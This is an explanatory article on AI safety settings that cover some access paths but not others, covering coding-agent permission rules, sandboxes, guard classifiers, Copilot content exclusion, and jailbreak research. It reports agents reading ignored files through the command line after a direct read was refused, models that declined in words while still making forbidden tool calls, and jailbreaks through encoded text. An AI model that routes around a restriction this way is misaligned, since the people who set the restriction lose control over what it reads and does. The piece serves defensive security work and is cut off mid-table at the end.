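# Safety settings enforced on some interfaces, modes or tools but not others

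## What a safety setting covers and where it is enforced

A safety setting restricts what an AI system may produce or do. It can determine which requests a model declines, which files an assistant opens, or which commands it runs. People and programs reach the same system in several ways, including an app, an API (the interface other software uses to call a model), a voice mode and various tools. A setting often covers some of these but not others, even though the same person may use both kinds and get the same result from either.

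A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read and edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. The model requests each action through a tool call, a structured instruction that the software carries out. Suppose a developer keeps passwords in a project file and forbids the agent's file-reading tool to open it. The software will then refuse when the model requests the file through that tool. But the agent can also use a command line, and many ordinary command-line programs can print a file. The developer's rule applies only to the file-reading tool, so it does not stop those programs, and the passwords can still reach the model.

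Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, lets users list files that the agent must not access, and the agent's own file tools then refuse to open them. Cursor warns in *Ignore files* that terminal commands run outside those controls and may still read the files. External tools connected through MCP, a common standard for plugging services into an agent, may read them too. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule against reading a file also covers the common file commands that the software recognises, but Anthropic notes that it doesn't cover a script that opens the file itself. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) includes an exercise in which readers test this with a dummy secret. The file tool refuses to read the secret, a short script prints it, and the same script fails once the reader turns on operating-system limits.

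An *access path*, or route, is a permitted way of reaching a model, a file or an action, such as the file tool or the command line. The *scope* of a setting is the set of interfaces, modes, tools and users it applies to. In the developer's case, the scope is a single tool. The *enforcement point* is where the restriction is checked, here the code that handles calls to that tool. A *coverage gap* is an access path to a restricted result on which nothing enforces the restriction. It violates complete mediation, the long-standing security engineering principle that every access to every protected object should pass a check.

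### Enforcement points, from the model outwards

A restriction can sit at several depths, and each check has different information to work with.

| Enforcement point | What the check has to go on |
|---|---|
| Trained behaviour: what the model learned to decline | The whole conversation, including its wording and apparent purpose |
| System prompt: standing instructions that the operator puts before the conversation | The same conversation, with the operator's wishes added |
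| Guard classifier: a separate trained model that checks inputs, outputs or actions and can block them | Whatever part of the exchange its developers pass to it |
| Permission gate: the part of an agent's software that allows an action, denies it or asks the user first | The name of the tool and the text of the call, before anything runs |
| Sandbox: limits that the operating system or a virtual machine sets on what a program can read, write or contact | The running program and the file or network address it tries to reach |
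| Account or regional limits | Who is asking, on which plan and from where |

A *learned refusal* is a model's trained tendency to decline certain requests. A *fixed rule* is a restriction written as configuration or code, which software outside the model applies. A system prompt consists of explicit instructions, but unlike a fixed rule, it works only as far as the model follows it, and that varies a good deal. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields and changed only the closing instructions of the system prompt, using a neutral version, a cautious one and one that urged the model to use its tools. Across these versions, the share of runs without a forbidden tool call varied by 21 percentage points in the least affected model and by 57 in the most affected.

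A limit stated in a chat is weaker still. Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a guard classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. If the user writes that the agent must not publish its changes yet, the classifier treats this as a reason to block, but it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation at each check. If the software shortens a long conversation and removes that message, the classifier may stop enforcing the limit. Anthropic therefore advises users who want a "hard guarantee" to write a deny rule.

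The classifier falls between the two kinds. It runs outside the agent's model, so the agent cannot choose to ignore it, but it is also a trained model and makes mistakes. Its developers remove the agent's prose and tool results from its input, leaving only the user's messages and the tool calls, so that neither the agent's arguments nor text on a hostile web page can influence its decision. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and allowed 17% of a small sample of 52 real actions that exceeded the agent's instructions. File reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier for speed.

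People confuse permission gates and sandboxes more than any other pair, perhaps because both can hold a list of forbidden files. A permission gate allows or blocks a command before it runs and, without a classifier, uses only the command's text to decide. The operating system enforces a sandbox while the program runs, so the boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests", according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. The sandbox is therefore stronger on the command line, but Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, not the built-in file reader. The University of Vermont's support page *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* says the most common mistake is believing that the sandbox restricts everything the agent reads.

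Gates usually work from lists. A *denylist* names what the agent may not do and allows everything else. An *allowlist* names what the agent may do, and the gate blocks everything else or refers it to the user. Denylists grow over time. In *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, Roy (2026) kept one to protect just two locations, a directory and a file, and it grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks. The last of its four revisions only fixed an oversight, adding the missing file rule for fifteen commands that already had a rule for the directory.

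Roy's problem also shows that some restrictions cannot be written as fixed rules. He works on a program that simulates fluid flow, parts of which are confidential. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, has to read those parts, but the agent must not. His container (an isolated environment for running software), permission rules and sandbox can refer to a user account, a path or the text of a command, but they cannot distinguish between the programs reading a file. Only the plain-language instruction file that the agent reads at the start of each session can state the full rule, and that file enforces nothing. I think this is a general problem with the checks in the table above, because those nearest the model have the most information about purpose but offer the weakest guarantee.

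### Three kinds of gap

Sometimes a setting never applied to the route in question. Cursor's ignore list does not cover the command line, and Claude Code's sandbox does not cover its file reader. Roy listed fifteen ways a protected file could reach his agent and compared them with his own configuration. The permission rules and the sandbox both covered two of them, the sandbox alone covered seven, the permission rules alone covered one, and neither covered the other five. The compiler is one of those five, because it must be allowed to read the files for the build to work, and it can also print them. Roy based most of these entries on documentation and tested only two of the routes, so the counts describe one set-up and do not measure how often a restriction fails.

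In other cases a check runs but interprets the action differently from the software that carries it out. A permission gate compares the text of a command with a pattern, but the command line then fills in variables, follows links and finds programs by more than one name. Similarly, a rule meant to confine downloads to one website can approve an address on that site that redirects elsewhere. Anthropic calls such patterns "fragile" in its permissions documentation, and says that a rule about a command covers the form the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Where software can detect the ambiguity, it can stop and ask, as Claude Code does when it cannot fully parse a command or when a command is longer than 10,000 characters. Most of the seven routes that only Roy's sandbox covered are of this kind, because the name or path his rules were written to match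 did not appear in the expected form.

Even when no list or parser is involved, a learned refusal can fail because the model declines in one format and complies in another. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's pharmaceutical scenarios, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, but in the same run it called the tools that fetch and export the restricted records. They counted 219 such contradictions under the cautious system prompt, with at least one in each of the six models. They scored the model's final message, written after its tool calls had ended, so some of these refusals may have come after the forbidden calls, though the order matters little to whoever owns the records.

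### Differences that makers intend

Some uneven limits are deliberate. Makers may give some users or interfaces looser limits, or change a default in stages, so two people can give the same agent the same task and meet different checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that the company first made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans and left it optional for enterprise customers and cloud platforms, to give administrators time to review the change. Anthropic has since extended the default to interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Unattended runs still start in a stricter mode, which denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has arranged it beforehand. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, start in manual mode.

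Whether incomplete enforcement is a design choice or a coverage gap depends on what the setting was for. Docker's agent software leaves files on a project's version-control ignore list out of listings and searches, but its read tool can still open them. Docker considers this reasonable because these files are mostly build output, which is clutter rather than secret, and it provides a separate list for content the agent should not have. A user who relies on the ignore list to protect a password file still has a coverage gap.

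### Who ends up on the open route

The person who bypasses a safety setting is often an ordinary user who isn't trying to. They may switch from one app to another, or approve a request without knowing what it involves. In the handbook's exercise, the approval prompt shows the name of a script but not that the script will read a forbidden file. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of such prompts, so user approval is a rather weak check.

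An agent can also end up using a tool that the setting doesn't cover because its first method failed. A Cursor user described this in a forum report, *Security/Privacy issue*, on a version from January 2026. The user put a login form on the ignore list. The agent declined a direct request for the file and explained why, but when the user asked for a change to the form, five of the six models tested tried to read the file through the command line. The sixth built an example file instead. This is one person's test of one task, and whether an attempt succeeds depends on which commands the user has approved in advance. The person who replied called it a known limitation. More persistent models probably do this more often. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) contrasts earlier models, which stopped when they met a restriction, with a long-running one that often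 kept looking for another way.

The third possibility is an attacker who uses *prompt injection*, which is text in a document, web page or tool result that a model follows as if its user had written it. The attacker needs no account on the developer's computer because the agent already has access, and the planted text only has to steer it towards a route without a check. When Anthropic's engineers described auto mode, they listed injection alongside overeager behaviour, honest mistakes and a model with goals of its own, though they said they did not see the last of these in practice. Their defence against all four is to block the action whatever its cause, which requires a check on the route the agent takes.

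## Why a check on one route does not protect what lies behind it

Unchecked routes were a problem long before coding agents existed. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and many of them needed to write their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) explained why the computers then on sale could not keep these users' data separate. The hardware limited which parts of memory a user's program could reach, but the operating system usually ran with that limit switched off because it needed access to all of memory. It also carried out users' requests, often with no way to tell who had made them. A user whose program could not read another person's data could therefore look for a way to make the operating system read it.

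### The reference monitor and complete mediation

Anderson proposed a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every reference a running program makes to data, devices or other programs against what the program's user may do. He required that it be tamper-proof, that the system always invoke it, even for the operating system's own code, and that it be small enough to analyse and test. Operating systems of the time ran to 100,000 instructions or more, and Anderson thought it practically impossible to validate one as a whole.

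A deny rule on an agent's file-reading tool doesn't meet the condition that a check always be invoked, because it doesn't cover files read through the command line. If the agent can edit its own permission settings, the rule isn't tamper-proof either. A guard classifier doesn't easily meet the size condition, because nobody can check a trained model line by line to confirm that it is correct. For shell commands, a sandbox comes closest to meeting the conditions, because the operating system applies it each time the running program tries to open a file.

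In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) listed eight design principles, two of which apply directly to coverage gaps. One is *complete mediation*, which requires a check on every access. They pictured a wall around each protected object, with a guarded door. In this picture, a coverage gap is a second door with no guard. The principle also applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It calls for caution about saved results too, because a program that checks once and remembers the result may keep allowing access after the owner has withdrawn it.

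The ability to change permissions can itself be a route to access. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that determining whether a user called O'Hara can reach a file requires asking whether O'Hara has access now, can change the list of people who have access, or can change who may change that list. The same questions apply to an agent with write access to its own configuration.

Under *fail-safe defaults*, the other principle, access is denied unless someone has granted it. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to come in and insiders may use only in an emergency. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for the principle on the grounds that it makes mistakes easier to notice. A legitimate user left off an allowlist gets refused and complains, so the mistake is soon found, whereas ordinary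 use may never reveal an entry missing from a denylist, because everything keeps working.

Complete mediation is an old and well-known principle, but Smith judged in 2012 that it had "failed to thrive", while others from Saltzer and Schroeder's list had become standard practice. One reason is probably that checking every access slows a system down. Saltzer and Schroeder were already warning against reusing the results of earlier checks to improve performance.

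### A check on the wrong party's authority

A system can check every access and still allow one it should refuse, if it checks the authority of the program instead of the authority of the person the program is working for. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler collected statistics on how customers used the programming language and stored them in a file in its own directory. To let the compiler write this file, the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

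Customers could also specify a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer specified the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system opened it, and the debugging output replaced the billing records. The operating system had checked the compiler's permission correctly. But the compiler held authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and had no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy called such a program a *confused deputy*.

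The simple repairs didn't work well. The compiler could have refused to write to its own directory, but some people had a legitimate reason to send output there. It could have refused to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, unforgeable tokens that identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a token for the output file, so a customer without a token for the billing file could not send output there.

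A coding agent is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. It works with the developer's permissions, but a stranger can steer it through prompt injection. If the gate checks only whether the agent may read a file, it allows the request no matter who prompted it. The compiler in Roy's build is also a confused deputy.

Hardy also noticed that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong later, when someone gave the compiler permission to write in its directory. Similarly, developers who connect a new tool to an agent can create a gap in a rule that nobody has changed, and rereading the rule won't reveal the gap.

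### The text of a command and its effect

Permission gates for the command line have a further difficulty, because they examine a command before it runs. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, define the two things that people mix up here. A deny rule is a predicate, meaning a test that comes out true or false, on the text of a command:

r : C × Aⁿ → {true, false}

C is the set of commands on the machine and A the set of possible arguments, such as file names and options. A denylist blocks a command if any of its rules comes out true. An operation, by contrast, is a change in some part of the machine, such as its files:

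o : S → S

S is the set of states that this part of the machine can be in, and the operation takes it from one state to another. Deleting a file is an operation in this sense, and so is printing one, because the output then contains the file's contents. Two commands perform the same operation if they leave the machine in the same relevant state, even if their names and inner workings differ.

The developer wants to block an operation, but a denylist rule checks only the text of a command. Chen and Lin therefore call an operation fully blocked if the denylist matches every command that could perform it, and incompletely blocked if it matches only some of them. Most of the published denylists they tested had such gaps.

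A denylist works only if it contains every command text that performs the forbidden operation on a given machine. The developer controls the list but has little control over which commands can perform the operation, and installing a program can add new ones. An allowlist works if it contains none of these commands, so the developer has to examine only the commands on the list, and a newly installed program stays blocked until someone adds it.

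None of this depends on faulty software. Chen and Lin assume that the gate matches every rule perfectly, and leave out the parsing errors that cause some real failures. A list of rules does not show what the developer intended, so their definitions assume that the developer meant to block any operation that at least one rule blocks. This could count a deliberate exception as an oversight. Longer lists can also block harmless work, because many commands have both a harmless use and a forbidden one, and a rule broad enough to stop the forbidden use often stops both.

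### What nobody can decide about a program in advance

An allowlist restricts an agent only as much as the most flexible command on it does. If the list permits an interpreter for a general-purpose language such as Python, the agent can write any program and run it under that one permitted name. The gate would then have to determine from a program's code what it will do.

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no method can do this reliably for every program. His theorem covers any property that depends on what a program does rather than how it is written, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. The original theorem concerns the results programs return. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) restates it for the actions a program performs while running, which is the form that matters for an agent.

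No gate can correctly determine, for every script, whether the script will ever open the password file. Suppose one could. For any program P, someone could write a script that first simulates P without letting it touch anything real, and then opens the password file. The script opens the file only if P finishes, so the gate could also be used to determine whether P ever finishes. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no procedure can determine that for all programs.

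*The Two Boundaries* (2026) argues that anyone who gives an agent unrestricted use of a general-purpose language, and then tries to govern it by analysing its programs, is attempting what Rice proved impossible. But Rice ruled out only an analysis that is right about every program. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) is more exact, and explains that no such analysis can be sound (never passing a harmful program), complete (never rejecting a harmless one) and certain to reach an answer, all at once.

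Developers can give up completeness and keep the other two. A conservative gate passes only what it can show to be harmless, and blocks everything else or refers it to the user. It might accept short commands with fixed file names and refuse any script it cannot fully analyse. It will reject a lot of harmless work or keep interrupting the user. Limiting the language also helps. Anderson had already observed that users who could not write general programs had fewer means of attack, though he warned that this did not remove the threat.

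Another option is to check each action when a program attempts it. Nobody can always predict whether a script will open a file, but the operating system can easily detect the attempt and refuse it. A sandbox works this way, and so did Anderson's reference monitor. A gate on tool calls can do the same for the calls that pass through it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) cites a result by Ray that such gates can enforce a policy if they can recognise, from the actions so far, that nothing forbidden has happened yet. "Never open this file" is such a policy. "Let the compiler read this file, but don't let the contents reach the agent" is much harder to enforce, because it concerns what happens to information after a permitted program has read it.

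### Why a refusal in one format may not carry over to another

A learned refusal has no list to complete and no program to analyse, so its gaps need a different explanation. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes and tested them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all current at the time. Their main test set had 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing.

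The researchers called one cause *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and decline harmful requests, and a user can word a request so that these aims conflict. GPT-4 answered 3% of the 32 requests when they were sent without added text. When the researchers added wording rules that made a refusal awkward to write, it answered 25%. When they reversed the meaning of those rules, it answered none, so the extra text alone did not cause the failures.

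The other cause, *mismatched generalisation*, matters more for access paths. A model first learns from a large and varied body of text, and its developers then train it to refuse using a much smaller and narrower set of examples. It can therefore handle kinds of input and output that the refusal training never covered. Wei and colleagues rewrote the requests in a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and asked for encoded answers. GPT-4 could decode the requests and answered 34% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it could not interpret the input. Because the more capable model was more vulnerable, Wei and colleagues doubted that making models larger would be enough to solve the problem.

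Wei and colleagues list unusual output formats, including structured data, among the things refusal training may not cover. A tool call is structured data, so a model that learned to refuse in conversation may not have learned to withhold the matching call. Speech and images could leave similar gaps. Extending the finding to tool calls, speech and images is an inference, because Wei and colleagues worked only through a chat interface. Cartagena and Teixeira's models sometimes declined in words and made the forbidden call anyway. These cases fit mismatched generalisation, but they also fit competing objectives, since the models had a task to finish and tools to finish it.

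Training against one kind of attack did not protect Claude v1.3 from others. It refused every request that relied on role play, even a harmless one with the same role-play wording. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks succeeded. Guard classifiers similarly cannot flag harmful content in an encoding they cannot decode. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be about as capable as the model they protect.

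They could not inspect how these commercial models were trained, and described their evidence as indirect. Later work has refined the two proposed causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, more than it has confirmed them. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls them a "prominent hypothesis" and tries to make them more precise by asking which kinds of language each training stage covered. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) present a test on one open model as support for mismatched generalisation, but their 70 requests cannot show which of the two causes was responsible.

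### Five routes, one of them weak

Fixed rules tend to leave a route open or closed, while a learned refusal fails some of the time on every route. An average over the routes can then be badly misleading. Suppose a model is available through five routes, and that harmful requests succeed 1% of the time on four of them and 30% of the time on the fifth. The average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 30) / 5 = 6.8%. But a user who knows which route is weakest succeeds with 30% of requests. A user who tries each request on all five fails only if every route refuses. If the routes fail independently of one another, the chance of success is

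1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.70 = 0.328, or 32.8%.

The table compares this case with two others. In one, the developer has fixed the weak route so that it fails as rarely as the rest. In the other, all five routes fail equally often and the average failure rate is still 6.8%.

| Measure | Four routes at 1%, one at 30% | All five at 1% | All five at 6.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the routes | 6.8% | 1.0% | 6.8% |
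| User who picks the weakest route | 30.0% | 1.0% | 6.8% |
| User who tries all five | 32.8% | 4.9% | 29.7% |

Repairing the weak route helps far more than improving the others. If the developer instead halved the failure rate on the four strong routes, the user who tries everything would still succeed with 31.4% of requests. But in the last column, where no route is weak, a persistent user still succeeds nearly as often as in the first.

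Real routes are unlikely to fail independently, since several of them often use the same model, which may be weak on the same requests everywhere. This overlap makes little difference in the first case, with one weak route and four strong ones. The figure for all five routes is 30% if the strong routes fail only on requests that the weak one also lets through, and 34% if no request succeeds on more than one route. Overlap matters much more with five equal routes, where the figure is 6.8% if they all fail on the same requests and 34% if no request succeeds on more than one.

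Averages can also hide a weak route that few people use. If only 2% of harmful requests in the first case went through the weak route, the overall rate would be about 1.6%, and the product would look almost as safe as one without the gap. Wei and colleagues avoided this by counting a request as answered if any of their attacks worked. On Claude v1.3, the best single attack succeeded on 84% of the 32 requests, but at least one attack succeeded on every request.

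The rates in this example are invented, and theory cannot supply real ones. Rice's proof guarantees that some script will defeat or stall any gate that tries to predict behaviour exactly, but it doesn't show how often an agent would write one in a day's work. Chen and Lin define what counts as a gap, but their definitions don't determine how many gaps a given list has. The two causes that Wei and colleagues identify can't be used to predict the failure rate of a new voice mode. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. They noted that people usually get past a protection mechanism by finding an error in how someone built it, which makes the time an attacker will need very hard to estimate. Finding a real failure rate requires testing a particular version of a product on a stated set of requests.

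## What makers' own documents say each setting covers

Before testing a restriction, a tester can usually look in the product's manual to find which routes the maker claims it covers. Manuals are better evidence of gaps than of coverage, because a maker has little reason to report a gap that doesn't exist, while a claim of coverage may be mistaken or true only of the newest version. A manual can't show that a restriction works. Manuals also go out of date, and many omit some routes.

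### GitHub Copilot's content exclusion

Content exclusion in Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, lets administrators list files that Copilot should ignore. According to GitHub, Copilot offers no inline suggestions (the completions that appear as a developer types) in an excluded file. It also doesn't use the file for suggestions elsewhere, chat answers or code reviews. Only organisations on the Business and Enterprise plans have the feature.

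Whom a Copilot content exclusion rule covers depends on who sets it. A repository administrator's rule applies to every Copilot user in the enterprise who works on that repository. GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* says that an organisation owner's rule applies only to people whose Copilot licence comes from that organisation, while an enterprise owner's rule applies to all Copilot users in the enterprise. If an organisation owner excludes a file, Copilot can therefore ignore it for one person but not for a colleague whose licence comes from a different organisation.

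The developer's Copilot program, such as the extension for the editor VS Code, sends the repository's address to GitHub's server, which returns the policy for that repository. The program then has to apply the policy. This probably explains much of the feature's history, since GitHub has to add that behaviour to each new way of using Copilot. This arrangement also means that a changed rule can take up to 30 minutes to reach an editor that has already loaded the old ones. The delay is a small example of the problem with saved results that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about.

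In January 2025 GitHub extended exclusion to Copilot on its website as a preview. By August 2026 exclusion worked in editors including Visual Studio, VS Code, JetBrains editors and Vim, and was still in preview on the website and in the mobile app. It applied to suggestions and ordinary chat but not to agent mode, in which Copilot finds and edits files on its own to complete a task.

In April 2026, GitHub warned on its configuration page that three products did not support exclusion: agent mode in editors, the command-line tool Copilot CLI, and the coding agent, which runs on GitHub's servers and is now called the cloud agent. By August, GitHub's main page on exclusion also listed edit mode as unsupported. The June version of *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* states that the agent will not ignore excluded files and "will be able to see and update them".

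In February, GitHub's *Copilot Content Exclusion REST API in public preview* (2026) announced that administrators could read and set exclusion rules from their own software, for an organisation or a whole enterprise. The command-line tool began enforcing those rules about six months later.

GitHub's instructions for testing an exclusion could also mislead an administrator. The test is to open an excluded file, check that no inline suggestion appears, and then ask the chat to explain the file. Exclusions already covered both of these features, so someone who ran the test in August would have seen the exclusion work without learning whether it applied to agent mode in the same editor.

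A reply on Microsoft Tech Community, written when exclusion did not yet cover the command-line tool, called exclusion an "IDE-level feature", meaning a feature of the code editor. It advised companies to assume that an agent can read whatever the developer can, and to keep secrets out of the working directory. That advice is sound, but the reply also suggested using the version-control ignore list, which keeps a file out of the shared repository and does not stop an agent on the developer's computer from reading it.

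GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* says that, as of 2 September 2026, both products respect the content exclusion policies that enterprise, organisation and repository administrators set. It names no other interface, so it is unclear whether two other routes do too.

GitHub's August pages say that exclusion doesn't work in agent mode in editors, but the software has changed since. Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reprints Microsoft's notes, says that by late October new agent sessions in VS Code ran by default on the Copilot harness. This is the same software that connects the model to its tools in the app and the command-line tool. Exclusion may therefore now work in agent mode, but GitHub's announcement doesn't say so, and VS Code still offers an older harness. Administrators would do best to assume that exclusion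 doesn't cover agent mode until a test with a dummy file shows that it does.

It is also unclear whether the setting covers the cloud agent. The April warning listed the agent, but the August version of the same page did not. GitHub may have added support, or someone may have only edited the page. The last explicit statement is from June. Administrators can opt a repository out of the cloud agent, which blocks the agent's access completely but also stops it from helping with files that it could safely read.

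GitHub lists smaller gaps even where exclusion works. As of August, exclusion did not apply to symbolic links (files that point to other files) or to repositories on remote filesystems. An editor may also pass Copilot information derived from an excluded file, such as the types and definitions of things the file declares.

### Claude Code's permission rules

Claude Code has deny rules, which block an action, ask rules, which require the user's approval, and allow rules, which permit it. It checks them in that order, and Anthropic notes that the first rule that matches applies, even if a later one is more specific. If a company denies every command for a cloud storage service, a developer can't use an allow rule to permit the harmless command that lists files. A deny list for files can contain exceptions, but an exception affects only rules from the same source, so a developer can't make exceptions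 to the company's list.

A deny rule in Claude Code can cover a whole tool or only some uses of it. If the rule names the whole tool, Claude Code hides the tool from the model, so the model can't call it. If the rule gives a pattern, the tool stays available and Claude Code blocks the calls that match. Denying the whole tool is much safer because an oddly written command can't avoid the rule by failing to match a pattern, but the rule doesn't block other tools that can do the same thing.

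When a rule forbids reading a file, Anthropic promises only a "best-effort attempt" to apply it to all the built-in tools that read files. The rule also stops the ordinary editing and writing tools, but not the tool for notebooks (documents that mix code with text), which needs its own rule. On the command line, it doesn't stop the scripts described earlier or commands that read a file without naming it.

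Claude Code accepts some rules that have no effect. If a developer forbids the search tool to look in a folder, Claude Code never applies the rule, because it checks searches against the rules for reading. Other rules can protect the wrong folder. A path that begins with a single slash is relative to the settings file that contains it, so a rule in a developer's personal settings that is meant for the project's secrets folder may instead protect a folder of the same name among Claude Code's own configuration files, and leave the project's folder unprotected.

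Coverage also depends on the version. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions* as of May 2026, read rules applied to the built-in file tools, recognised file commands, files the user mentions in a request and text shared by a connected editor. By November, they also covered shell redirections, which feed a file into a command or write its output to one, as well as images whose paths the user pastes in and the names in folder listings. The sandbox applied only to commands in Bash, the usual Linux and macOS shell, in May, but included PowerShell, Microsoft's equivalent, by November. Anthropic ties many of these checks to version numbers, so the same settings file can protect less on an older installation.

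An upgrade can also narrow what a rule covers. Before version 2.1.268, a rule that denied the whole web-fetching tool also stopped the agent from reading artifacts, which are pages that Claude publishes on Anthropic's website. It no longer does, and a company that wants the old effect has to add another rule. Anyone who had the old rule and upgraded without changing any rules opened a route, much as Tymshare's staff did when they gave the compiler a new permission.

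### Combining file rules with the sandbox

When a developer turns on Claude Code's sandbox, the software combines the paths and web domains in the permission rules with the sandbox's own limits. The permission gate and the operating system then both enforce a single rule against reading a file. For the developer with the password file, this blocks the route that the rule alone leaves open.

The sandbox is harder for a command to get around, but users can loosen it more easily. The University of Vermont tells its staff that nobody can undo a deny rule in the administrator's managed settings. The sandbox's read limits, however, combine entries from every settings level, and an entry that allows a read overrides one that denies it, so a user can widen access. The university therefore recommends permission rules for files that Claude should never touch. In August it noted that the sandbox did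 not run on native Windows, so a company with a mix of computers would have its protection on only some of them.

Turning on the sandbox also changes when Claude Code asks for permission. By default, commands inside the sandbox run without asking, even if a developer has a rule that Claude Code must ask before every shell command, because Anthropic treats the sandbox boundary as a substitute for the prompt. A rule to ask about one particular command still applies. This is a reasonable tradeoff, given how readily users approve prompts, but a developer who wanted to see each command will no longer be asked about sandboxed ones, even though the rule hasn't changed.

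### Which level of settings wins

Claude Code reads settings from several places, including managed settings, the user's own file and a project file stored with the code. Managed permission rules take precedence, and even options typed at launch cannot override them. If a rule at any level denies an action, no other level can allow it.

Claude Code ignores the project file's allow rules until the user agrees to trust the folder, because a stranger may have written the file. It applies the deny and ask rules immediately, since they only restrict. Other settings have a less protective order of precedence, with the project's overriding the user's. One example is hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in a session. Anthropic warns that a project may turn hooks back on after a user has turned them off in personal settings.

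Some mods, which are add-ons that users can install, answer permission checks and can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. They can do this on a computer with no managed settings if the user hasn't signed in through a Team or Enterprise plan. With managed settings or such a login, the deny rule applies unless the organisation decides otherwise. In May, Anthropic wrote that "deny rules always take precedence". Individuals who still rely on that statement may want to check which mods they have installed.

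Cowork, a newer agent in Anthropic's desktop app, runs shell commands through a tool with a different name, so a rule tied to the old name would ordinarily miss it. Claude Code applies a deny rule for the whole shell tool to Cowork's version too, but never carries an allow rule across. If the two tools differ, any mistake will therefore lead to an extra refusal or prompt rather than an unwanted command.

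Anthropic's permissions page doesn't state which of the main session's rules are inherited by subagents, the helpers that an agent starts to handle part of a task, so a developer who depends on inheritance needs to test it. An administrator can forbid particular subagents or restrict the options they start with, such as the model, but a restriction on an option doesn't apply to a call that leaves the option out. VS Code has a comparable feature in preview, nested sessions that can run on a different harness from their parent. Each chat has its own permission level, so a user who tightens the main chat has to tighten the nested ones separately.

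### Sandboxes and tool lists that stop at one host

Other settings depend on where the agent runs. On 7 October 2026, GitHub (2026) made a local sandbox for Copilot generally available. The sandbox limits which files, networks and login credentials Copilot's tools and commands can use on the developer's computer, and an enterprise can require it. It works in Copilot CLI, the Copilot app and VS Code sessions that use Agent Host, a separate process that keeps an agent running after the user closes the editor. It covers external tools connected through MCP only "where supported".

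IlSoftware.it's *GitHub Copilot aggiunge una sandbox locale*, an Italian report on the September preview, adds that the sandbox didn't cover cloud sessions or sessions on remote machines. The app and the command-line tool kept separate settings, so restricting one did not restrict the other. On Linux, the sandbox could not separately block the programs it started from reaching the local network.

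If a computer could not enforce the chosen policy, the preview sensibly made the command fail instead of running it unprotected, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. VS Code does the same for companies that require sandboxing, and since November it has told the user why it blocked the command.

Companies can also restrict which MCP servers, the programs that supply those external tools, an agent may use. Previously, VS Code could limit users to servers in a company registry, and it blocked any others even if an administrator had put them on the allowlist. Microsoft changed this on 4 November 2026, and now only the enterprise allowlist determines which servers are permitted. The change applies to servers that VS Code starts itself, not to those that Agent Host manages. Sessions on the default Copilot harness run through Agent Host, so editing the allowlist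 may not have the same effect there.

The same release fixed a temporary gap. If VS Code failed to refresh the company's policy, perhaps because of a network error, it dropped the registry restriction until the next successful refresh. It now keeps the last policy it received, which is safer than having no restriction, even if that policy is outdated.

### Differences by plan and by request

GitHub deliberately treats companies and individuals differently. On the Business and Enterprise plans, the cloud agent is off until an administrator enables it. Individual subscribers have the agent from the start and don't have content exclusion, though they can opt their own repositories out of the agent. This difference could create a coverage gap for a company, though not for an individual, who never had a setting to rely on. Exclusion rules apply to Copilot users within the enterprise, so a contractor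 who works on the company's code with a personal subscription may fall outside them.

VS Code makes another deliberate exception for files that a user attaches to a chat. Copilot can read them with the sandbox on, even if they are outside the project. The permission lasts for the session and doesn't allow writing. If the company's managed settings contain their own list of readable paths, VS Code doesn't add the attachment to it. This is close to the remedy Hardy proposed for his compiler, because the user identifies the file and grants permission to read it in one step.

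Claude Code has a mode that skips all permission prompts. Anthropic recommends it only inside a container or virtual machine where the agent can't do damage. Administrators can disable the mode, or allow it and confine the built-in file tools to the project's directories. That limit holds even in this mode, but it doesn't cover the command line, so the container or virtual machine still matters.

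The table shows what the main settings cover, according to their makers' documents. Several of these products changed within a few months, so the dates matter as much as the entries.

| Setting | Covered routes | Uncovered or unconfirmed routes | Date of documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
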